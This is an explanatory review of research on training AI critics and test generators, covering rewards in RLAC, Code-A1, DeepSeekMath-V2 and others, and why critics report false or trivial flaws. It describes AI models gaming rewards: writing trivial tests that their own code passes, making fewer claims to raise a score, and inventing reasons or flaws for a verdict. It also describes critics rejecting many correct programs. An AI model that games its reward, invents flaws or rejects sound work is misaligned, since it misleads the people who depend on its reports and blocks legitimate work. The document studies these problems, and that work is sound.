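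*RLAC* also compares the trained critic with a fixed one. Over three rounds of training on code, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, as the generator adapted to that critic. The trained critic's share stayed above 39%. With the trained critic, the final generator solved 93.3% of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard set, compared with 92.1% with the fixed critic, a difference of about two problems.

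A smaller model's biographies had a slightly higher FactScore with the fixed critic than with the trained critic (0.825 against 0.817), but they contained fewer correct claims, about 18 each compared with about 22. With the fixed critic, the model had learned to make fewer errors by making fewer claims, and whether that is worse depends on the reader.

By the sixteenth round, about 60% of the claims that the trained critic called false were true, compared with about 81% for the fixed critic. The prompt requires the critic to name exactly one false claim in every biography, and the biographies were getting better, so these errors don't necessarily mean that it accuses for the sake of accusing.

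In another run, the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones. FactScore ended at 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. The generator improved only when its rewards depended on real verdicts from the external validator, so opposed rewards alone did not help here.

### Why Code-A1 uses two models

A single language model can write both the programs and the tests. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Code-A1* that this is unsafe if the model can see the program while it writes the test, because it can write trivial tests that its own program will pass.

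The arithmetic is easy to follow in a simplified case. Suppose the coder's reward is the share of tests that its program passes, and the tester's reward is half for valid tests and half for the share of tests that the program fails. A model that earned the sum of both would receive

pass + ½ × valid + ½ × (1 − pass) = ½ + ½ × valid + ½ × pass.

The total is highest when the tests are valid and the program passes all of them, so the model would benefit from writing tests like ([2, 5], 5) for `largest` and avoiding negative numbers. Earlier systems prevented this by hiding the program from the tester, but the tests then became generic. Code-A1 trains two separate models. The tester can read the program, but it doesn't share the coder's reward, and its own reward falls as the program passes more of its tests. Wang and colleagues compare this with a single model that cannot see the program, so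 their results don't measure how much collusion would occur if the model could see it.

The tester writes five tests at a time, and its reward is

α × validity + (1 − α) × difficulty,

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. Validity is the share of tests that run on the reference solution, don't repeat each other and have correct outputs. Difficulty rises as the program fails more of them. Code-A1 also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed. Once the book has entries for a problem, difficulty depends on whether the new tests are harder for the program than the recorded ones.

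Unlike ATGen, Code-A1 replaces a wrong expected output with the correct one and keeps the test. The test ([2, 5], 2) becomes ([2, 5], 5), which `largest` passes, so it earns no reward for validity or difficulty. The test ([-3, -1], -3) becomes ([-3, -1], -1), which `largest` fails, so it still earns the difficulty reward but not the validity reward. In ATGen, this second test would earn only the point for format.

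The balance between the two parts, set by α, affects how well the tester learns. With α at 0, the tester was not directly rewarded for predicting outputs correctly, and training became unstable. Its combined score for correct and bug-revealing tests was 3.94, compared with 7.14 when α was 0.5. With α at 1, the tester settled on trivial tests.

In one published case, the tester learned to focus on the kind of input that could expose a program's bug. The program was supposed to find all distinct triples of numbers in a list that add up to a target, but it sometimes returned the same triple twice. Before training, four of the tester's eight tests contained repeated numbers, and none of them exposed the bug. After training, all eight contained repeated numbers, including [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1], on which the program fails.

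The coder also wrote better programs when the tester could read them. Hiding the code lowered the smallest model's coding score on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, from 72.69% to 68.66%. At the largest size, the separate coder and tester only slightly outperformed a single model that wrote both programs and tests, with an average coding score of 70.72% compared with 70.39%.

Collusion can also be prevented with a single model. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write both programs and tests, and lets it read the program it is testing. The method, Test Cases Scaling, scores programs only on tests from the original dataset, so writing an easy test does not raise the model's reward as a coder.

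### Correct tests first, damaging tests later

ATGen and Code-A1 reward a test for being correct and for making programs fail at the same time, while Test Cases Scaling introduces these goals in two stages. In the first stage, a test earns 1 if its output agrees with the reference solution and it isn't copied from the problem's examples. In the second, it must also make a particular faulty program fail. The correct test ([2, 5], 5) earns full reward in the first stage and nothing in the second, while the incorrect test earns nothing in either.

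Xu and colleagues chose this order because the second reward is too rare for a weak model to learn from. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on that reward from the start, it stayed near zero for a long time. They move to the second stage once about 75% of the model's tests are correct. The faulty programs come from the model's own recent attempts, so the bugs change as its programming improves.

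The model then writes several programs for a problem and one test for each program, runs every program on all the tests, and submits the program that passes the most. On TACO, a set of programming problems, the 7B model solved 14.36% before training and 24.09% after. Choosing among 16 programs in this way raised the trained model's score to 35.35% and the untrained model's to 18.67%.

Xu and colleagues also prove when such a vote can be trusted. Let e be the share of tests with a wrong expected output. Let d be the share of tests that are correct and that a given faulty program fails, taken for whichever faulty program is hardest to catch. If there are N programs, at least one of them correct, and K independent tests, the chance of choosing a faulty program is at most

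(N − 1) × exp(−K(d − e)² / 2),

provided that d is greater than e. False tests subtract directly from useful ones. With 16 programs, e = 0.25 and d = 0.5, the limit is about 3% for 200 tests. For the 16 tests of the experiment it comes out above 1 and guarantees nothing, so the gains on TACO rest on measurement rather than on the proof.

The bound treats every false test as equally harmful, although some don't affect a vote. Suppose the choice is between the faulty `largest` and its repaired version. Both fail the test ([2, 5], 2), so it doesn't change the result. The faulty version passes the test ([-3, -1], 0) and the repaired one fails it, so this test favors the faulty version. A tester would make this mistake if it worked out its expected outputs by following the faulty program's logic.

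When Xu and colleagues trained with only the first reward, for correct tests, adding the model's own tests to a known example test raised the score for 16 programs only from 35.83% to 36.70%. After training with both stages, adding them raised the score from 36.26% to 39.40%. Unlike ATGen's figures, these give some evidence that rewarding damage improves the tests beyond making them correct.

### How far the opposition goes

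Papers on test generation call several different arrangements adversarial. In RLAC the critic's and generator's rewards are fully opposed, while in Code-A1 they are partly opposed. In ATGen only the tester learns. In Test Cases Scaling the same model writes the program and attacks it, and it is not penalized as a programmer when an attack succeeds.

The methods differ in how much reward a tester could earn if the program had no bugs. An ATGen tester could still earn two of its three points by writing correct tests. A Code-A1 tester with α at 0.5 could earn half its reward before the Mistake Book has any entries. The critic in *RLAC* would earn nothing, and so would a tester in the second stage of Test Cases Scaling, though Xu and colleagues give it only faulty programs at that point. The incentive to find fault with sound work is therefore strongest where a critic gets no reward for being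 right about it. Even there, a false claim fails validation and earns nothing, so a critic can't do better by inventing a flaw in a sound answer.

All of these judges search for failing inputs. During training, the algorithm samples many tests and reinforces those that work. A single answer can also show signs of a search. In a reasoning trace that Xu and colleagues published, the model considers several ways a program might miscount drawn scores in a football match, then tries to build a test that would expose the error. However, the model is prompted to do this, as are the models in ATGen and Code-A1. The trace shows that the model can hunt for a failing input when told to, which a model with no lasting interest in failure could also do.

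The search's results depend on the validator. For code, *RLAC* uses reference solutions from another language model. The researchers kept those that did well on the dataset's tests, which themselves contain errors. Suppose such a reference returns nothing for an empty list, while `largest` returns 0. A critic that submitted an empty list would win a point, even though the task never specified the correct output. Training would then reinforce searching for differences from the reference, which are usually but not always bugs. The critic cannot edit the program during this training, and its reward depends on a single test or a small batch, so the setup provides little evidence about incentives that span episodes.

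All these safeguards need a trustworthy answer to compare with. Xu and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method, since many tasks have no verified solution. They suggest checking tests with another model or by seeing whether repeated answers agree. Either check would let the correctness rule apply to more tasks, but a false test could then earn a reward whenever the check made the same mistake as the tester.

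## How often are reported flaws false or trivial, and how much of that is plain error?

When researchers asked five general-purpose models whether short programs met their descriptions, the models rejected between a quarter and three quarters of the correct programs. Nothing in the test rewarded them for objecting. Most of the evidence on false reports fits ordinary causes: critics misread code, don't know what its users want, and report more faults when a request hints at one. The share of reports that are correct also falls when faulty programs become rarer, even if the critic stays the same.

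### Explanations that need no motive

The repaired version of `largest` starts `m` at the first element of a non-empty list. A critic might report a bug in it for several reasons unrelated to wanting to find one.

- The critic can't follow the work. It loses track of the loop and concludes that the function returns the wrong number. If this is the cause, more capable models should raise fewer false alarms, and errors should be most common where the reasoning is hardest.
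- The critic doesn't know what the user intended. It reports that the function crashes on an empty list, which is true, but the user will never pass one. Running the program confirms a report like this, so only information about the program's purpose can rule it out.
- The critic trained mostly on faulty work and has learned to expect a fault. More sound programs in its training should then reduce its false alarms, and a critic that trained mostly on sound work should miss faults instead.
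- The prompt implies that there is a fault. Changing the wording should then change how often the critic objects to the same code, whether the code is sound or not.

Counting false alarms can't tell these causes apart. It helps more to change one condition at a time and see whether the count moves.

### The same critic on better code

Suppose a critic has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%, and it reviews 1,000 programs, half of them faulty. It reports 400 of the 500 faulty programs and 100 of the 500 sound ones, so its precision is 80%. Now suppose only a tenth of the programs are faulty. The critic makes 80 true reports and 180 false ones, and its precision drops to 31%. The critic has not changed. In general,

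precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F),

where b is the share of programs that are faulty (the base rate), R the recall and F the false alarm rate. This assumes one report per program, and that a report on a faulty program names the real fault. To keep its precision at 80% when a tenth of the programs are faulty, the critic would have to cut its false alarm rate from 20% to about 2%.

A critic will therefore look much better on a benchmark where half the programs have bugs than on code that is mostly sound. If the generator improves over time, its programs will contain fewer bugs, and a larger share of the critic's reports will be false.

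The share of faulty programs in the training data matters for a similar reason. Suppose an odd-looking loop condition occurs twice as often in faulty programs as in sound ones. A program with that condition is faulty about 95% of the time if nine in ten programs are faulty, but 18% of the time if one in ten is. A critic trained on the mostly faulty programs and then used on the mostly sound ones would assign high confidence to reports that were mostly wrong. The planted bugs in CriticGPT's training may have had this effect.

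Checking for many possible faults also produces false reports. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose ways in which a scientific model might disagree with its data, then runs a statistical test on each. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one. The method therefore requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. In one trial it kept five of 20 critiques. Four correctly identified the variable missing from the scientific model, and the fifth described a real mismatch but not its cause. A critic without the tests gave generic advice, and revisions based on it often added irrelevant variables along with the right one.

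### How often models reject correct programs

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, used more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models had to judge each program without running it. The plain prompt asked only for a yes or no. The fullest prompt added that, if the answer was no, the model should explain why and fix the code. These are the results for HumanEval:

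| Model | False alarm rate, plain prompt | False alarm rate, explain and fix | Recall, plain prompt | Recall, explain and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 97.6% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 82.9% | 93.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 93.3% | 95.1% |

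With the fullest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 120 of the 164 correct programs, up from 43. It also caught the four buggy programs that it had previously missed. The prompt doesn't claim that the code has a bug, but two of its three steps apply only if there is one. This may explain some of the increase in false alarms, but it can't explain all of it, because GPT-4o's false alarm rate also rose to 58.5% when the prompt asked it to explain its answer, whether yes or no. The same request slightly lowered the false alarm rates of Gemini and Mistral.

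By the formula above, GPT-4o's precision with the plain prompt would be 79% if half the programs were faulty and 29% if a tenth were. These figures are close to those for the imaginary critic. With the fullest prompt, precision would be 58% and 13%.

These figures count every rejection of a buggy program as a true report, even if the explanation is wrong. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy HumanEval program, its explanation named the right type of bug only 59% of the time. Some mismatches are just disagreements over categories. In one example, a loop that should run until a number reaches 0 stops at 12. GPT-4o classified this as missing logic, but the official label was a wrong value.

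Jin and Chen also sorted the 4,190 explanations the models gave for rejecting correct code. About 61% were claims of a logic or boundary error, such as < in place of ≤. Another 26% were based on a misread requirement or one that the task didn't contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so false reports on these tasks were mostly invented bugs rather than nitpicks.

This pattern is consistent with critics misunderstanding the code or the task, but a model's stated reason may not be what led to its verdict. GPT-4o's explanations contradicted its verdicts 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it rejected code that it described as correct in its explanation.

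Running the code removed most of the false alarms. Jin and Chen ran the original program and the model's proposed fix on the benchmark's tests and some extra ones, and overturned the model's rejection of the original if it passed. The average false alarm rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%. The filter had an advantage, because correct programs were bound to pass the benchmark's own tests. Still, many of the "fixes" left the program's behaviour unchanged.

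Some of the rejections may have been fair, because a task description can allow several readings and the benchmark's solution follows only one. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

There is some evidence that false alarms fall as models become more capable. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues had models judge answers to problems in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. Within each model family, larger models rejected fewer correct answers, but they did not reliably accept fewer wrong ones, and some accepted more. This is what we would expect if false alarms came from failing to follow the work. However, checking an answer is easier than checking every step of a proof, so the trend may not carry over to proofs.

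### Changing the words around the code

The clearest evidence about prompts comes from keeping the code the same and changing what surrounds it. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues did this in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026). They collected 435 C and C++ snippets with a security vulnerability, along with a harmless counterpart for each, and asked eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether each snippet was safe.

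In one comparison, the prompt asked the model either to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify potential violations of them. Asking for violations raised recall by an average of 19.6 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 18.3. These are different tasks, so a model that reports more doubtful cases when asked for "potential" violations may just be following the prompt.

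It is harder to excuse a critic for being swayed by a supposed earlier verdict. Claude's detection rate was 28 percentage points higher when it was told that an automated analysis had marked the code VULNERABLE than when it was told SAFE, and its false alarm rate was also 32 points higher. Most models shifted in the same direction, but GPT 5.2 flagged fewer snippets when the label was VULNERABLE.

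Across all the models and wordings, each extra percentage point of recall came with about one extra percentage point of false alarms. According to Shahriar and colleagues, changing the wording affects how readily a model labels code "vulnerable" but doesn't make it better at telling vulnerable code from harmless code. Half the snippets were vulnerable and precision stayed close to 50%, so the models flagged harmless code almost as often as vulnerable code.

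Prompt wording can also make a critic report fewer flaws. Telling it that recognising safe code avoids delays from false alarms cut recall by 25 points on average compared with a neutral prompt, while warning it about security breaches hardly changed recall.

When a prompt changes a critic's verdict, the critic still has to give a reason, and it can invent a flaw to do so. GPT 5.2 flagged nine vulnerable snippets only when the prompt attributed them to a senior security engineer. It identified the real vulnerability in two, was partly right in two, and was clearly wrong in five. One of these snippets crashes if two attributes have the same name, but GPT 5.2 reported a pointer problem that didn't exist. Nine cases is a small sample, and the researchers had limited explanations to ten words.

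The prompt had more influence when the code was harder to judge. Changing the supposed earlier verdict shifted detection by about 20 points for vulnerabilities that require reasoning about a program's state, and by about 13 points for those with a recognisable pattern. So a critic that can't follow the code seems to rely more on hints about what it should find.

### Real behaviour, wrong expectation

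A critic that runs code can avoid making up what the code does, but it can still be wrong about what the code should do. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built a bug-hunting agent from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. For each part of a Python package, the agent reads the documentation and code, then proposes properties that should always hold. For example, the result of `largest` should be an element of the list it was given. The agent then writes and runs tests that try many inputs. If a test fails, the agent considers whether the test itself is wrong before writing a report.

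The agent examined 933 modules from 100 packages and wrote 984 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the reports and judged 44% invalid, 24% real bugs not worth reporting, and 32% real bugs worth reporting. The sample is small, so the true share of reports describing real bugs could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. The sample also excluded the fifth of reports that the model itself had scored lowest, so the share among all 984 is probably lower.

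Some reports were invalid because the agent mistook intended behaviour for a flaw. It reported that `LookupDict`, a class in the `requests` library that builds on Python's dictionary type, didn't behave like a dictionary. That was true, but a maintainer had explained in 2022 that it wasn't supposed to. Of the five reports that the researchers chose to send to developers, one still described intended behaviour, in which a function for the date of Easter returned days other than Sunday under the Julian calendar. Three of the others led to accepted fixes, including one for a NumPy function that should never return negative numbers but sometimes did.

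People also found these judgments hard. Before the two reviewers discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the error in the precision figures therefore comes from the validators.

The model's own scores partly separated its good reports from its bad ones. When it scored all of its reports against more refined criteria, 18 of the 21 with full marks were valid. Many of the false reports may therefore have come from a low bar for reporting rather than an inability to identify weak reports.

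More context can make precision much higher. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) tests six models on finding further instances of known kinds of bugs. Several tended to label code as buggy when given only the code. Precision improved when the prompt included the fix for a similar bug or a written rule describing the pattern. Llama 4 reached 92.2% precision with such a rule.

### What happened to curl's reports

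Bad reports can be a misleading guide to a critic's motives, as the curl project's bug bounty shows. The share of its reports that were confirmed fell below 5%. In *Death by a thousand slops*, the project's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2025), classed about 20% of submissions in the first half of 2025 as obvious "AI slop", or careless AI-generated text, and suspected AI in many of the rest.

The reward for these reports went to the people who sent them. LWN, a free-software news site, reports that Stenberg tried asking senders whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Yet he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Much depended on who used the tools and how carefully they checked the output.

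Within months of the last bounty payments, the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, April 2026) put it at 15–16%, about where it had been before the surge in AI reports, even though almost every report now involved AI and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Heavy use of AI therefore need not mean low precision. The end of the bounty may have driven away careless senders, but AI tools had also improved, so the recovery can't show how much the money mattered.

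Later scans by AI companies and security firms show what AI critics report when no bounty hunters are involved. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the project judged that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

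Precision was therefore 11% for vulnerabilities but 91% for flaws of any kind. The scanner rarely invented problems, but it greatly overstated their importance. Many were theoretical problems that no user had ever met. Curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the 11% figure, and Stenberg notes that human reporters also struggle to judge which flaws qualify. A critic that doesn't know how people use curl, or what its maintainers consider dangerous, would make the same mistake even if it had nothing to gain. The scanner also helped find one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl for a long time.

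### A critic that approves too much

Critics can also approve too readily. The model in *Stepwise Think-Critique* solves mathematics problems and judges each of its own steps as it goes. After supervised training alone, it approved nearly everything and caught 11.4% of its wrong answers.

Its training examples may have contributed to this. Even a failed solution usually consists mostly of correct steps, so a model that learns to imitate verdicts on those steps is mostly trained on approvals. Judging its own work may also have contributed, since Lu and colleagues found that models better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

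The researchers then trained the critic with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict matched whether the final answer was correct. The critic now caught 42.6% of wrong answers, and its false alarm rate rose from 1.2% to 10.2%. If half the answers were wrong, the share of its objections that were right would have dropped from 90% to 81%. The reward favoured correct approvals as much as correct objections. The main change was that the critic no longer approved nearly everything, although the extra false alarms alone might suggest that training had given it a goal of finding faults.

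### How much is left for an incentive to explain

Part of the false reporting can be explained without an incentive, because changing the prompt can make it appear or disappear in the same model. Out of every 100 correct HumanEval programs, GPT-4o rejected 73 with the fullest prompt and 26 with the plain one, so the fuller prompt accounts for 47 of the rejections. Much of the low precision on mostly sound code comes from base rates, since there are few real flaws to find. Missing context is the most likely explanation for reports like the one on `LookupDict`, and for most of the bugs that OSS Scanner called vulnerabilities.

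The cause of the remaining 26 rejections is less certain. Misreading is the most natural explanation, because larger models reject fewer correct answers and most of the stated reasons were mistaken claims about logic. But the earlier training of these chat models had rewarded responses that people liked. If people tend to prefer a review that finds something, that training could have taught the models to object even though the test didn't reward objections. A study would have to compare critics that start from the same model and train on the same programs but have different rewards to show how much an incentive adds to plain error.

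## Does changing the critic's reward change what it invents?

Critics give more accurate explanations when their reward depends on whether the flaws they name exist, as well as on the verdict. This does less to stop them from condemning sound work. How often they do that seems to depend more on how much sound work they see in training.

### Full marks for the wrong reason

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write and check mathematical proofs in ordinary language. They began with a critic that reads a proof, lists any issues and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof should get 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or missing details 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs on the same scale. As long as the critic followed the required format,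 its reward was

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is the critic's score and s is the expert's.

Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even, and the proof says only that 3 + 5 = 8. One example can't prove a general claim, so an expert gives this proof a score of 0. A critic that also gives it 0 earns a reward of 1, whether it gives the expert's reason or falsely claims that 3 + 5 is not 8.

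The problem affects any critic whose reward depends only on its verdict. *Judging the Justification* (2026) points out that two judges who are right equally often can earn the same reward while giving very different reasons.

DeepSeek's critic can be rewarded for inventing a fatal flaw only when the proof is actually flawed. If the proof is sound, inventing a fatal flaw earns 0 and approving the proof earns 1, so the critic never gains by rejecting a proof it has correctly judged sound.

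A critic that can't tell whether a proof is sound may still do best by reporting an error. Suppose it correctly estimates a 40% chance that the expert gave the proof 1, a 30% chance of 0.5 and a 30% chance of 0. Scoring the proof 1 would earn the critic an average reward of 0.55, while scoring it 0.5 would earn 0.65. The critic therefore does better to report a minor error it hasn't found, even though there is a 40% chance that the proof is sound.

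### Checking the flaws themselves

Shao and colleagues closed the gap with a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the flaws reported by a critic exist and whether they justify its score. Experts first rated a set of the critic's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their ratings. The critic's reward then became

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_format is 1 for the right format and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. In the example, the correct explanation earns 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 and the invented one earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. Multiplying the parts matters, because an average of R_score and R_meta would still give the invented explanation half marks.

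The average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. We would expect this if the original reward had left the analyses unsupervised, since the critic could improve them without changing its scores.

However, the meta-verifier also measured the quality of the analyses, so the measured quality would also have risen if the critic had learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier overrates. Besides receiving the new reward, the improved critic trained on the experts' ratings of analyses, so it practised recognising bad criticism as well as avoiding it.

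Given the starting average of 0.85, at most 15% of the analyses can have received a 0, and at most 30% can have been imperfect, if those all received 0.5. The original reward did not penalise invented flaws or favour them over real ones. The critic could therefore have invented its reasons on every flawed proof without losing reward, but most of its analyses were already good.

In the last two rounds of training, the critic and meta-verifier replaced the human experts who labelled new proofs. The critic analysed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported an issue. If enough of the harshest analyses passed a majority vote, the proof received their score. If no reported issue was confirmed, the proof was labelled sound. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks. But a mistake that both models make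 could become the label, and R_score would then reward the critic for repeating it.

Repeated checking also increases the chance that a false alarm will rule out a sound proof. For the hardest problems, the system searched for a proof that passed 64 checks in a row. If each check independently had a 5% chance of inventing a flaw in a sound proof, only about 4% of sound proofs would pass. The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64, so the critic rarely invented flaws in them. But the search favoured proofs that the critic rated highly, so the critic's false alarm rate on other sound proofs may be higher.

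DeepSeek also trained the generator to criticise its own proofs. Before this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate critic could easily find flaws. Its new reward, for a response in the right format, was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-analysis score,

where the self-analysis needs both an accurate score and real issues. A wrong proof with an honest account of its errors earns 0.24, and a wrong proof that the model calls correct earns 0. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

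Unlike most critics, this one controls the work it criticises, so it could create a flaw in order to report it. It would then lose the 0.76 for a correct proof and gain nothing, because an accurate assessment earns the 0.24 whether or not the proof is correct.

### One starting model, two rewards

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *AdvancedMathBench*. They trained one version of a model with a reward for the right verdict on a proof, and another with a reward that also depended on how well the model's explanation matched an expert's notes on the same proof. A meta-verifier judged the match using those notes, so it didn't have to work out for itself whether a flaw existed. It agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

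They then kept the second reward and changed the training data. The table shows the results on 94 proofs the critic had not trained on. Recall here is the share of faulty proofs the critic rejected, for whatever reason.

| Training | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.6% | 23.9% |
| Reward for the verdict | 67.3% | 34.5% |
| Reward for the verdict and explanation | 72.1% | 33.9% |
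| The same, with extra proofs that were mostly faulty | 79.8% | 43.2% |
| The same, with sound proofs added | 77.0% | 18.6% |

Rewarding explanations helped the critic catch more faulty proofs, but it changed the false alarm rate by only 0.6 points, which amounts to less than one proof. The training data had a much larger effect. Extra expert annotations, mostly of faulty proofs, raised the false alarm rate by about nine points. The researchers then kept the reward the same and added about 1,200 sound proofs, which they had made by having models repair faulty ones, and the rate fell by almost 25 points. This supports the idea that critics raise false alarms partly because they have learned to expect faults.

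The table includes only verdicts, so it can't show whether the critic named real flaws. Kong and colleagues measured this for existing models on 888 proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the faulty proofs, but it both rejected the proof and gave an explanation that agreed with the experts' for only 55.1% of all the faulty proofs. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore had a wrong or incomplete explanation, and a reward based only on verdicts would have treated them as fully correct.

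The same model's false alarms had a different cause. It rejected 95 sound proofs, and in 94 of these cases it was too strict, treating conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation as serious errors. Most of these faults were exaggerated rather than invented, so a meta-verifier that checked only whether each issue existed would miss many of them. It also has to check whether the issue justifies rejecting the proof, as DeepSeek's does.

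### Inventions that a matching reward allows

A reward for finding known flaws may not discourage a critic from inventing others. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers, list their reasons and choose the better answer. The reward multiplied a score for the choice by a score for how well the reasons matched a human's. When the reward depended only on the choice, the models' reasons became less like the human's during training. The combined reward reversed this, and the share of human reasons that the model also gave rose from 25% to 37%.

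The score for reasons was average precision, which is higher when matching reasons come first. If the human gave one reason, a model that lists it before an invented one scores 1, and the reverse order scores ½. An invented reason at the end of the list therefore doesn't lower the score. The 37% doesn't reflect such inventions either, because it measures only the share of the human's reasons that the model recovered.

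Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean making the right choice for the wrong reason. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Their results give no evidence of that, since a model can choose correctly for a bad reason without having such a plan.

Some critics can report a flaw in a form that a fixed rule can check. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, trained critics to decide whether an image fits its description and, if it doesn't, to draw a box around the error. The reward for the box is the area it shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. A box that contains the correct one but has twice its area scores 0.5, and larger boxes score even less.

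On a benchmark of verdicts, critics trained with this reward did about as well as critics trained with another model judging their written explanations (0.661 against 0.662 for one starting model, and 0.671 against 0.670 for another). Zhang and colleagues prefer the boxes partly because a critic can learn to exploit a model that judges its explanations. A box can rarely capture a flaw in a proof or program. For code, a failing input serves the same purpose if a reference solution supplies the correct output.

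### When a comment is worth a developer's time

Code reviewers need to decide whether a suspected bug is worth reporting as well as whether it is real. Trębacz and colleagues built OpenAI's Codex reviewer around their formula for the value of a report, which weighs the cost that a correct comment saves against the costs of checking it and of a false alarm. Solving the formula for P, the chance that the comment is correct, shows that it is worth posting when

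P > (C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm).

Suppose checking a comment takes the user 5 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 10, and an unreported bug would waste 60. The comment is worth posting if its chance of being correct exceeds 15/70, or about 21%. For a typo that would waste only 2 minutes, the threshold is 15/12, which is above 1, so the comment is never worth posting.

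The same formula helps explain why OpenAI tolerates over-sensitive checkers during training. These checkers grade code while a generator learns to write it, and no developer has to read their reports. If checking takes no human time and a false alarm does as much harm as one wasted minute, the threshold falls to 1/61, or under 2%. The checkers can also use extra information about the training task, so they don't have to guess as much about what the user wanted.

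Over-sensitivity still causes problems, because the generator learns from the false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the generator may start to write overly cautious or stylised code to pass the checker. For `largest`, this might mean adding checks for inputs the user will never supply. They therefore treat training a reviewer for developers as a separate task.

Several changes reduced false alarms in the deployed reviewer without a new reward. Instructions to report only serious bugs raised precision but lowered recall. Access to the whole repository and the ability to run code improved both, and the reviewer caught more critical issues with fewer false alarms.

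OpenAI then trained GPT-5-Codex specifically for code review. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), experienced engineers who rated its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects found fewer of them incorrect or unimportant. This suggests that training reduced false and trivial reports. But OpenAI doesn't specify the reward in its accounts, and GPT-5-Codex was also trained on many other programming tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the reward's effect.

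By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests, or proposed code changes, a day. It commented on 36% of those written entirely by Codex's cloud agent, and 46% of these comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. Both rates are well above the 21% threshold in the example, but they don't measure precision. An author may accept an unnecessary fix, especially if Codex writes it, or ignore a real bug that seems minor. More than 80% of reactions to comments were positive, although authors who didn't react may have felt differently.

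Even experts found it hard to tell which comments were correct. In a talk, Trębacz recalled dismissing comments on her own old code, then finding after an hour's work that Codex was right. If checking takes 60 minutes, the threshold in the example rises from 21% to 100%, so even a comment certain to be correct would only break even. An input that makes the code fail could cut checking back to minutes, and the reviewer could then usefully report bugs it was much less sure of.

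### Rewards for a better revision

A critic's reward can also depend on what the generator does with the critique. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, had a generator answer a maths question, read a critique and answer again. The generator did not learn during this training. In early experiments, they tried three rewards for the critic:

- Revision reward: 1 if the revised answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
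- Improvement reward: the revised answer's correctness minus the original's.
- Correction reward: 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

With the revision and improvement rewards, critics became too conservative and encouraged the generator to keep its answers, even when they were wrong. With the correction reward, critics became too aggressive, helping to fix more wrong answers but also putting more correct answers at risk.

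A simplified case shows why. Suppose that approving an answer leaves it unchanged. Objecting to a wrong answer gets it corrected 40% of the time, and objecting to a right answer spoils it 50% of the time. Let p be the chance that the original answer is wrong. With the revision reward, objecting beats approving when

0.4p > 0.5(1 − p),

so p must exceed 56%. The improvement reward subtracts the same amount from every critique of a given answer, so its threshold is also 56%. With the correction reward, spoiling a right answer loses only 0.2 points. The condition becomes

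0.4p > 0.5 × 0.2(1 − p),

and p needs to exceed only 20%. A critic that sees a 30% chance of an error should approve the answer under the revision reward and object under the correction reward.

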